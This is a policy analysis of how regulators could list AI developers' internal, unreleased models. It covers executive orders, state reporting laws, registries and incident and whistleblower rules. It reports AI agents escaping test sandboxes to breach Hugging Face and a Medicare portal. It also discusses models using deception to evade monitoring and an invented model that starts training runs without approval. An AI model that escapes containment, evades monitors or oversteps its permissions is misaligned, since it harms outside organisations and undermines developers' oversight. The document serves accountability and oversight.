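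The length of the window was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. Under the final order, section 3 cannot be read as authority for a compulsory licence or permit. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wanted to see advanced systems without setting up a formal approval process.

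Several companies had already agreed to show models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which made similar agreements in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give access to their major new models before and after public release, but the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

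Meta was not on The Decoder's list. Three weeks after the order, Moon (2026) reported in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* that officials were asking Meta to submit its models for review. The officials knew to ask Meta because it was widely known to build large models.

The government has kept the framework secret, so it is hard to judge how well it works. CBS News reported in August that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and in September that the White House had still not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for it to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

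### Models with no release date

The June order barely covers a model that its developer does not plan to release. The 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so without one, no date would prompt the developer to contact the federal government, even about a dangerous model like the internal-only one that OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face attack.

The provision for models "under development" is more promising, because it does not mention release. A developer could use it to ask the NSA about a model that only its own researchers will ever run. But a developer has little reason to do so, and may not know that it should. The threshold is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company that has never dealt with the NSA would have to guess whether to ask about its model.

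De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suggests a sensible remedy for the guessing. Export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish the level of compute or capability that triggers a review and keep the tests classified. Outsiders could then also see which companies should have come forward.

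The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model could be excellent at designing training runs for its successor and still fall below it. The two skills probably overlap, since both require good programming, but a developer could have an important internal research system that the NSA would classify as not covered.

A developer may also fear what happens after it shows officials a model. De Mooy describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while the framework was being prepared. A company that expects similar treatment has a reason to keep quiet about a model the government has not yet noticed, so companies are most likely to volunteer the models they intend to announce anyway.

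### Washington's request about Britain

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models before release by agreement with developers since its creation in 2023. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

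Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives more of Politico's account. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official said the White House wanted to secure the country's own systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The company appeared to be following the request, though its explanation doesn't establish this. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

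On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the short-lived restriction and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The episode shows how easily access by consent can change. A request from Washington was enough, AISI had no legal right to insist, and Washington reversed its position within weeks. AISI at least knew that Mythos 5.1 existed, because the model had users outside Anthropic. If a developer withdrew access to a model that only its own staff used, AISI might not notice.

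### What can be said for voluntary access

Officials can still learn much more about what a known model can do through a voluntary agreement than they would have through the Commerce rule. The rule would have produced answers to written questions, while an agreement lets testers use the model itself, often with help from the people who built it.

Voluntary arrangements are also quicker to set up than statutes. Trump's officials finished their framework about two months after he signed the order, while S.2938 had gone almost a year without a vote. This advantage is smaller when the government already has a suitable power. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent its mandatory survey less than three months after Biden's order.

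Supporters also argue that compulsion would slow the industry. In a statement carried by CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, the White House said that overseeing every new model would chill free speech and innovation. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the order "gets the balance right". The risk of slowing the industry is a serious argument against making developers wait for approval, but a much weaker one against requiring them to report that a model exists. Reporting would not delay a release, and the Commerce Department expected it to take each company a few hundred hours a year.

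Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told CBN that the order gave the NSA director too much discretion. He feared that officials could "weaponize" it against companies in conflict with the government, such as Anthropic. If officials might misuse even a voluntary scheme, they could do more harm with a compulsory one. But De Mooy's account suggests that consent protects companies less than it seems to. She describes the government applying pressure and developers probably deciding that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A statute could at least limit what officials may ask for and let a company appeal.

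Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. That power would not produce a list of internal models either, because companies do not release them.

The main weakness of relying on consent to build the regulator's list is that a developer may lawfully say nothing about an internal model. The Congressional Research Service warns more generally that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. A law could keep testing voluntary and require developers only to send a brief notice that a model exists.

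### A compulsory national registry

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes that governments keep a central database of frontier models. The registry is meant to show governments what developers are building and let officials identify the models a regulation covers. It would also support new rules and help civil servants develop expertise in AI. Models would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard to be included, so the registry would mostly collect information developers already have.

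Each entry would cover:

- the organisation that developed the model, and whether its weights are open;
- its size, its general architecture and the compute used to train and retrain it;
- the amount, type and source of its training data;
- the hardware used, and the security protecting the model;
- its functions, the results of the developer's tests and the monitoring planned after deployment.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep details only for the most capable model on each measure. The threshold would be high enough to exclude models already deployed when the report appeared but low enough to include the next generation.

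The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would tell an official far more about a model than New York's does. But developers would have to register a model only before public deployment, so models used only by a company's own staff would not appear. The main method of enforcement would also miss these models, because it requires outside users to check that a model is registered. That works well for a chatbot whose customers can refuse to buy it, but an internal model has no outside users. The second method is a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover. It could apply to internal models if developers had to register them, but it would have little effect on a laboratory with no sales.

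Some of the registries that McKernon and colleagues cite as precedents apply whether or not anything is sold. REACH, for example, requires companies to register chemicals once they manufacture more than a tonne a year. The US Federal Select Agent Program records which organisations handle certain dangerous substances, who has access to them and how they are secured. A similar AI registry would list a model once a company had trained it or started using it, and would record the company's plans for it in a separate field.

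The government could, for example, give a developer 30 days to register after a training run takes a model past the threshold. Suppose managers approve a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 February. Training lasts from 1 March to 31 May and passes the threshold on 31 March. Staff begin using the model on 15 June. The table shows when officials would first have to hear about it, assuming the developer obeys the law and takes part in the voluntary scheme.

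| Arrangement | If the company never releases the model | If it releases the model on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule proposed in 2024 | 15 April | 15 April |
| Executive order of June 2026, for a covered model | No set date | From 1 November |
| Registry before public deployment (McKernon and colleagues) | Never | Before 1 December |
| Registry within 30 days of passing the threshold | 30 April | 30 April |

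A deadline based on training therefore covers unreleased models. If the 30 days ran from the end of training instead, the entry would be due on 30 June, two weeks after staff had started to use the model. Neither deadline gives notice before training starts, as the Commerce rule could. To get both, a drafter could ask for a short notice of planned runs and a fuller entry after training.

### Federal proposals since the June order

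Congress is considering several transparency proposals, most of which concern public products. A House bill from Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set disclosure rules for foundation models. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* reports that developers would have to document a model's training data, testing and compute before commercial deployment. The sponsors want to help users decide whether to trust a model. Because the requirement applies only to commercial deployment, it would not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

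Gold (2026) reported on 24 September, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, that senators have also proposed a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would add independent audits and security testing to disclosure by frontier developers, according to De Mooy. She also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. Congress could learn of an internal model this way, but only after such an incident had been reported.

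The Decoder reports that on the day of Trump's order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suspects that OpenAI has commercial motives as well as safety concerns, since large companies can afford a federal review more easily than small ones. Pre-release testing would not cover models that are never released, though an auditor or a whistleblower might reveal one.

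The White House responded to the summer's incidents with another agreement. On 29 September, Trump, Elon Musk and leading figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which each company would adopt four layers of control and audit. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, the companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and how well the models keep to their assigned goals. These controls could cover internal models and produce useful records, but Ynet does not mention any duty for companies to give the government a list of their models.

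A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, comes closer to covering the systems that the other schemes miss. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group put it forward in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out how the government should deal with developers.

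Such a duty suits internal systems because it depends on the work they do. A company that used an unreleased model to write training code or run experiments would have something to disclose even if it never planned to sell the model. Officials could add that model to a list only if the law required enough detail. If companies had to give the name, compute and permissions of each system involved, the disclosure would be close to an inventory of their most important internal models. If the law required only a general description, a company could report that AI wrote 90 per cent of its code without saying which model wrote it.

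## What a report on an internal system contains and when it is due

California requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. New York will require the same from January 2027.

Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

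| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Normal interval | Every three months | Every three months, within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter |
| Other schedules | The developer sets one, if reasonable, and informs the Office in writing | The developer requests one, and DIGIT must agree |
| Officials who may read the summary | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorised to know |
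| Maximum penalty for sending none | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

According to the National Law Review, New York's 30-day limit comes from guidance by the Department of Financial Services. The Act specifies only the three-month interval.

California has less control than New York over whether a company can use a different reporting schedule. A company could tell the Office of Emergency Services that it will report every six months, and the Office could object only by arguing that that schedule is unreasonable. In New York, the company would have to keep reporting every three months until DIGIT agreed to a change.

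### Why a summary of risk is not a list of systems

Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. The texts that AGORA and the New York State Senate publish do not require a developer to name any model, say how many it uses internally, or give their compute or permissions. A developer could plausibly comply with one page saying it had assessed its internal models, found no catastrophic risk above its own threshold, and kept its existing safeguards.

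Even if that page is accurate, an official might learn very little from it about which models exist. Suppose a developer uses six frontier models internally. It assesses three research models together because they have the same safeguards, assesses a fourth separately, and decides that the other two are so similar to its public chatbot that they need no new assessment. The state receives summaries of two assessments, which cover four models, and an official cannot tell from them that the developer uses six internally.

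A model that the company has trained but not yet used would also be missing, because it poses no risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper add that the laws require only summaries, not the underlying test data, methods or incident logs. Those records would also help compile the list, since a test result normally identifies the version tested.

Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a developer from leaving out a model it knows to be dangerous. But they excuse good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly judged a model harmless could rely on this exception. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the exception was one of several changes that softened the bill. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed internal-use assessments from the public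 disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the Office of Emergency Services should have received summaries throughout the year. The public cannot obtain them through a records request, and the law does not require the Office to say how many it received. The Office must publish an annual report starting in January 2027, but only on critical safety incidents. New York's annual report, which begins in 2028, may include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore publish how many developers filed and, if it has asked them, how many internal models they use.

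### Questions about internal models

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose fuller reports in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They suggest fifteen questions in four categories, and hope developers will use the paper for public documents as well as for confidential reports to California, New York and the EU.

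| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few public tests; the share of internal computing that goes to running them; where their abilities differ from those of public models | Shows how dangerous the models may be and how fast the company is progressing | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to race; testing takes effort |
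| Usage | The tasks; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to the training process that human experts review, and how | Identifies risky uses and the possible scale of an accident | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model | Gives outsiders some assurance and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers find the same weaknesses |
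| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; the worrying behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Shows whether the company manages risk well and who controls powerful models | Embarrasses companies with poor procedures; may discourage honest self-examination |

They suggest testing capability with RE-Bench, which measures skill at AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which measures skill at programming. They acknowledge that the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. A law should therefore name the ability developers must test and let the authority change the test.

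Some evidence supports the benefits. A staff member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's disclosure that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before making Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff. An official who knew this could ask what the tests found and whether anyone had the authority to extend the 24 hours.

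The risk to honest self-examination is particularly serious under the state laws, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. The developer's duty to follow its own published framework limits this risk somewhat.

Unlike Kwon and Casper, Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as any model that does "privileged tasks" inside an AI developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. This makes sense for studying accidents, since a public model with permission to change training code may be as dangerous as a secret one. But it would leave out an unreleased model that only trades shares or sorts social media posts. A regulator's list should cover both kinds of model, with one field for privileged tasks and another for whether anyone outside the company has access.

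For companies worried about the burden, Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures as priorities:

- the worrying behaviours that the company monitors and its planned responses;
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to the training process that human experts review.

A developer could answer all four without identifying any model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave these lower priority than information about how companies use and monitor the models.

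That order suits a reader who wants to judge a company's safety practices, but an official who needs to know which models to ask about would put the number and names of the models first. Listing them should add little to the cost of reporting. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from setup, including building an inventory of internal models, and a company that can answer their questions properly will already have that inventory.

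### A filing that supports a precise demand

The filing below is for the invented model with 200 billion active parameters, called R-4. Its total training compute passes 10^26 FLOP on 1 April 2027, near the end of its reinforcement learning, and the company files on 15 April. Several fields come from the questions that Charnock and colleagues propose. The example adds names, versions, compute and dates so that an official can refer to one specific system.

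| Field | Invented entry | What an official could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Model and origin | R-4, which the company made by training its base model B-4 further; no release planned | Records of how the company built R-4 |
| Compute | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the original run and 9 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | The calculation and the computer logs behind it |
| Versions | R-4a refuses harmful requests; R-4b complies with any request | The weights of R-4b |
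| Use | Since 12 April, R-4b has written training code and started small training runs without approval | The code that sets these permissions, and a list of the runs |
| Human review | R-4b works for up to nine hours without direction; engineers review 40 per cent of its changes | A log of the changes that nobody reviewed |
| Tests | On 9 April, R-4b broke into 22 of 40 simulated networks | Full results, including the number of attempts at each network |
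| Safeguards | A monitoring program checks R-4b's actions; staff tried to defeat it on 10 April | The report on that test |
| Access | 180 research employees | The rules for granting access |

If the law allows it, an official could now demand the full results of the 9 April test and a copy of R-4b's weights from that day. Without the filing, the official could ask only for something like "all records about dangerous internal systems". The company could object that the request was too vague, or decide for itself which systems were dangerous.

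The demand for weights would fail if the developer had overwritten them. Staff might retrain R-4b every week, and by July the version that broke into 22 networks could be gone. So a law should require developers to keep a copy of any version whose test results they report, perhaps for a year.

DIGIT may be able to require a form like this under the rule-making power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential way to submit summaries, but it expressly lets the Office make regulations only about federal incident-reporting rules that could replace the state's own. California would probably need to amend the law to require a particular form.

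### Three ways to set the deadline

A report can be due when a model passes a threshold, before staff begin to use it, or on fixed dates. The table compares these options for R-4, which passes the threshold on the first day of a quarter. It assumes a two-week limit for the threshold notice and a one-week limit for the notice before use. The quarterly dates follow New York's guidance and assume that the company assesses the risk as soon as it uses a frontier model internally.

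| When staff use R-4 | Within two weeks of passing the threshold | One week before internal use | Quarterly summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 April 2027 | 15 April | 5 April | 30 July |
| Already in use since February | 15 April | No date | 30 July |
| Not until 1 October | 15 April | 24 September | 30 January 2028 |

A threshold notice has the same deadline in all three cases, and it is the only one that reveals a stored model. It depends on the developer calculating its compute correctly, and it does not cover use that starts later.

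Notice before use can come earliest, and it lets officials ask questions before the model gets access to anything important. It fails in the second case because R-4 was below the threshold when staff started using it in February, so no notice was due then. When R-4 later passed the threshold, it was already in use. A drafter could fix this by treating a model that passes the threshold while in use as a new deployment. The rule would still need to define clearly when use begins.

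The quarterly summary is the slowest. Because R-4 passes the threshold on the first day of the quarter, the state may wait 120 days to hear of it. Staff will have used R-4 for 109 days by the time the summary is due, and even then the company does not have to name it. If R-4 had passed the threshold on 30 June and had already been in use, the wait would have been only 30 days.

### The case for quarterly reports

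Fixed dates still have advantages, especially over a deadline tied to a model's public release. Developers already test their models and publish documents about them at release, but they are usually in a hurry, so staff would rush any report that could delay it, and safety researchers would lose time they could spend on better work. A release deadline would also encourage companies to think that the danger starts at release, although the model may already have been in use inside the company for months and someone could have stolen its weights. If the reporting duty were burdensome enough, a company might avoid it by not releasing its best model.

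A full report before internal use would probably cause even more rushing, because developers start using new versions internally more often than they release models. Companies would also object more to describing unreleased models than released ones. With a quarterly report, staff can plan the work, and one report can cover models that never reach the public.

Fixed dates also make it easier to notice a missing report. If a known developer sends nothing by 30 July, DIGIT can write to it on 31 July. DIGIT cannot tell whether a developer that sends no threshold notice has broken the law or trained no new model. Charnock and colleagues think a fixed schedule is easier to enforce than reports that depend on changes to a system.

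The drawback of quarterly reports is that officials must use old results to judge newer models. This is tolerable if models improve slowly and steadily and developers keep a margin of safety. If AI begins to speed up AI research, the model in a quarterly report might be two generations out of date by the time an official reads it, and reports would have to be more frequent.

Charnock and colleagues would combine the approaches by requiring a report after any significant change in internal use, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. If the company last reported on 31 March, its next report would be due by 29 June, or earlier if starting to use R-4 on 12 April counted as a significant change. They would always require developers to report new uses of AI for privileged tasks. They admit that frequent changes could lead companies to rush their reports or file them improperly, and that "significant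 change" still needs a firmer definition.

The length of each report could depend on how much capability or risk has increased since the last one, an approach that draws on a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If little had changed, a quarterly report could mostly confirm the previous safety case, the developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. A large jump in capability would require a full report.

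The objection about rushing applies mainly to risk assessments, which can take weeks, and much less to a one-page entry of facts the company already has. A law could therefore require the entry within two weeks of passing the threshold or before the first privileged use, whichever comes first, and leave the assessment to the quarterly report. For R-4, the entry would be due by 12 April and the assessment by 30 July.

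### Trade secrets, records requests and theft

A competitor could learn from the filing on R-4 that an unreleased model exists, how the company divided its compute between the two stages of training, and how much work the company trusts the model to do alone. Charnock and colleagues accept that such details could expose a company's research strategy, including a new training run long before release. But the filing goes to a public authority, so the damage depends on whether competitors see it.

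Companies have already published some information of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported wide internal use of its Mythos model in the later stages of development, and that OpenAI said its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training. Developers evidently don't keep every internal use secret, but they choose what to publish and when.

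SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act. The state's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on access, so the law includes a finding that publishing the summaries could threaten public safety.

New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421, but section 1422 requires developers to send the summaries. A journalist who wanted a summary could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't apply to it. A court would probably reject this argument, because section 1422 says that developers submit the summaries confidentially. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

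Theft is a more difficult problem. The filing contains no weights, but a foreign intelligence service that stole it would learn which companies have valuable unreleased models, what those models can do and how many employees have access to them. The service probably already assumes that the best-known developers have unreleased models, so the filing would help it most with obscure developers, which are also the ones a regulator most needs to find.

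*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting who receives information according to its kind. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including compute, data and training methods. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. Governments would need to be able to protect highly sensitive information and have the technical skill to understand it.

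DIGIT will receive reports through a secure portal, according to Infobae. The portal protects reports in transit, but the state must also protect them in storage. DIGIT is a new office, so legislators should ask about its security before it collects a list of the country's most valuable unreleased models.

Leaving some details out of the file would also reduce the damage from a theft. Charnock and colleagues distinguish general methods for training a model to behave well, which reveal few specific weaknesses, from details of a particular safeguard, which could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. The invented filing therefore mentions that a monitoring program exists but not how it works, and omits where the company stores the weights. Officials who needed those facts could inspect the documents at the company's offices without taking copies.

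Charnock and colleagues recommend general summaries, redactions and sometimes a short publication delay for public documents. They concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that finds its practices inadequate. Companies may well see that as a drawback, but finding inadequate practices is one of the reasons for requiring the report.

### Sharing reports between states

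In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation. The platform is a natural choice for DIGIT, which is part of New York's financial regulator.

Section 1422 of the RAISE Act lets DIGIT share summaries of internal-use assessments with other governmental entities at its discretion, considering factors such as ongoing risks and the need to coordinate. The Act doesn't limit sharing to other states, so a federal department could also receive the summaries. A department with the powers in S.2938 could use a good summary to decide what information to demand.

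California seems less able than New York to share its internal-use summaries. Kwon and Casper write that both states may pass reports to other authorities, but the clause they cite in SB 53 mentions only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees, not internal-use summaries. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to those summaries to people with a specific need to know. New York could therefore send its summaries to California but might not receive California's in return.

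Sharing a report may also expose it to disclosure under another state's public-records law. The RAISE Act exempts a report that DIGIT passes on from disclosure under New York's public-records law, but an official in another state would have to follow that state's own law, which may contain no such exemption. DIGIT should check that law before it gives the state access.

Each extra copy of a filing is another target for theft. If ten states each kept a copy and each had a 2 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18). A shared platform could reduce this risk by keeping a single copy, although thieves could try to get in through any official's account. New York could limit the exposure by showing all participating states only the developers' names and the number of internal models each had reported,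 and opening a full filing only to a state that explained why it needed it.

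## Checking whether the list is complete

Suppose the company that owns R-4, the invented model in the filing above, submits an accurate form on time. An official could check the compute figure, the test results and the permissions and find nothing wrong. But the company might have left a second model, R-5, off the form, and the official would not find it by checking R-4's entry more carefully.

Accountants face the same difficulty with a company's books. They can check that the warehouses on a list exist by visiting a few, but to find out whether any are missing, they start from a different record, such as rent payments, and check that each warehouse in it also appears on the list. To check a list of AI models in the same way, a regulator needs to start from a source other than the developer's own filing.

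OpenAI's first statements about the attack on Hugging Face show how a true account can be incomplete. Fortune (2026) noticed that the company blamed a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed to the magazine that the company had mentioned two models but had said only that a combination was involved. That statement would be accurate whether or not other models also took part.

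A drafter can make omissions riskier by requiring a senior officer to sign a statement that the list contains every model above the threshold. Leaving out R-5 would then make the statement false, but the authority could use it against the company only after somebody had found R-5.

### How unlisted systems came to light in 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face followed on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten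 days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

The public learned about the main model in stages. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release, although the term "pre-release model" had suggested a product on its way to market. The company had since deactivated and encrypted it. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that this model had primarily driven the incident and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small number of staff had used it, according to the technical report that CyberScoop quotes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, that overstepped its limits in a separate test.

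On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it had found in its old records, and one of the models involved was internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The break-ins happened during evaluations dating back to April, so Anthropic may have held evidence of a breach for three months without realising it. Anthropic knew about the internal model throughout, but outsiders learned of its involvement only from this disclosure.

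In the third case, OpenAI's agents gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The company learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Such a report helps the regulator check its list only if it identifies the model the agents were running on.

No law then in force clearly required either company to tell an authority that a particular internal model existed. California's quarterly summaries did not have to name models, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and federal law imposed no general duty to disclose. The EU's duty to notify depended on whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

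All three cases became known because a system had affected an outside organisation, so they give no idea of how many internal models exist.

### Incident reports

State laws now require developers to report some accidents. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set these deadlines for a "critical safety incident":

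| | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
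| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

New York's wording leaves a developer less room to delay by continuing to investigate. A company that strongly suspects an incident can't wait for its final report before it starts counting the 72 hours. In California, the same company could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident.

The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, which may be the police, so it might take some time to reach the office that keeps the regulator's list.

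Each law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

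The fourth kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it, an exception that Davis Wright Tremaine also notes in New York's definition.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this list well. Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage seems to have been far below the billion dollars in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind could plausibly cover it. OpenAI says that its models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. But OpenAI could argue that its models broke through the controls without deceiving anyone, and the law does not define "deceptive techniques".

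The early signs were even less likely to qualify as a critical safety incident. If the events of late May had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report them to California by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack, and the state would have had time to ask which models were in the test. A federal bill that CNA describes would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Such a duty would reveal more systems because it would not require serious harm first.

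The Medicare case shows how much the deadlines differ. If New York's law had applied and the access had counted as an incident, a report on 10 September would have been late even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August. Under California's rule, the same report would have been on time if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. Neither deadline would have helped between June and August, when the company did not know about the access.

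Even an incident report filed promptly may not identify the system. The California and New York forms must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. They don't have to ask for the model's name, version or compute, although an agency could add those questions. An official who sees a "yes" to the question about internal use at least knows there is a system to ask about.

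Smaller developers also have less reason to comply. The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, but the penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large ones. The well-funded laboratory that New York's register misses would face no fine under California's SB 53 for not reporting an incident.

Members of the public can report incidents too. Hugging Face could have reported the attack to California as soon as it noticed, but it couldn't have named the model because it did not yet know who the developer was. The states must review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. An office that wants to find unlisted systems should read both, because a victim's report with no matching developer report is a good reason to start asking questions.

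### Employees who come forward

An employee can reveal a model that has never caused an accident. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who only keeps the training computers running might not.

A covered employee may take information to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The recipients do not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although developers send that office their summaries of internal-use risk.

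Employees can enforce this protection in court. Once an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order temporary relief that stays in effect during an appeal, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

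Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of the Act. But neither group can report a missing model as a violation if the law does not require companies to list their models. Suppose an engineer knows that her company uses R-5 and has never told the state about it. Unless the company has broken another duty, or R-5 poses a catastrophic risk, she has no violation or danger to report. If the law required companies to list internal models, she could report the simple fact that R-5 was missing from the list, and she would have a clear legal basis for protection.

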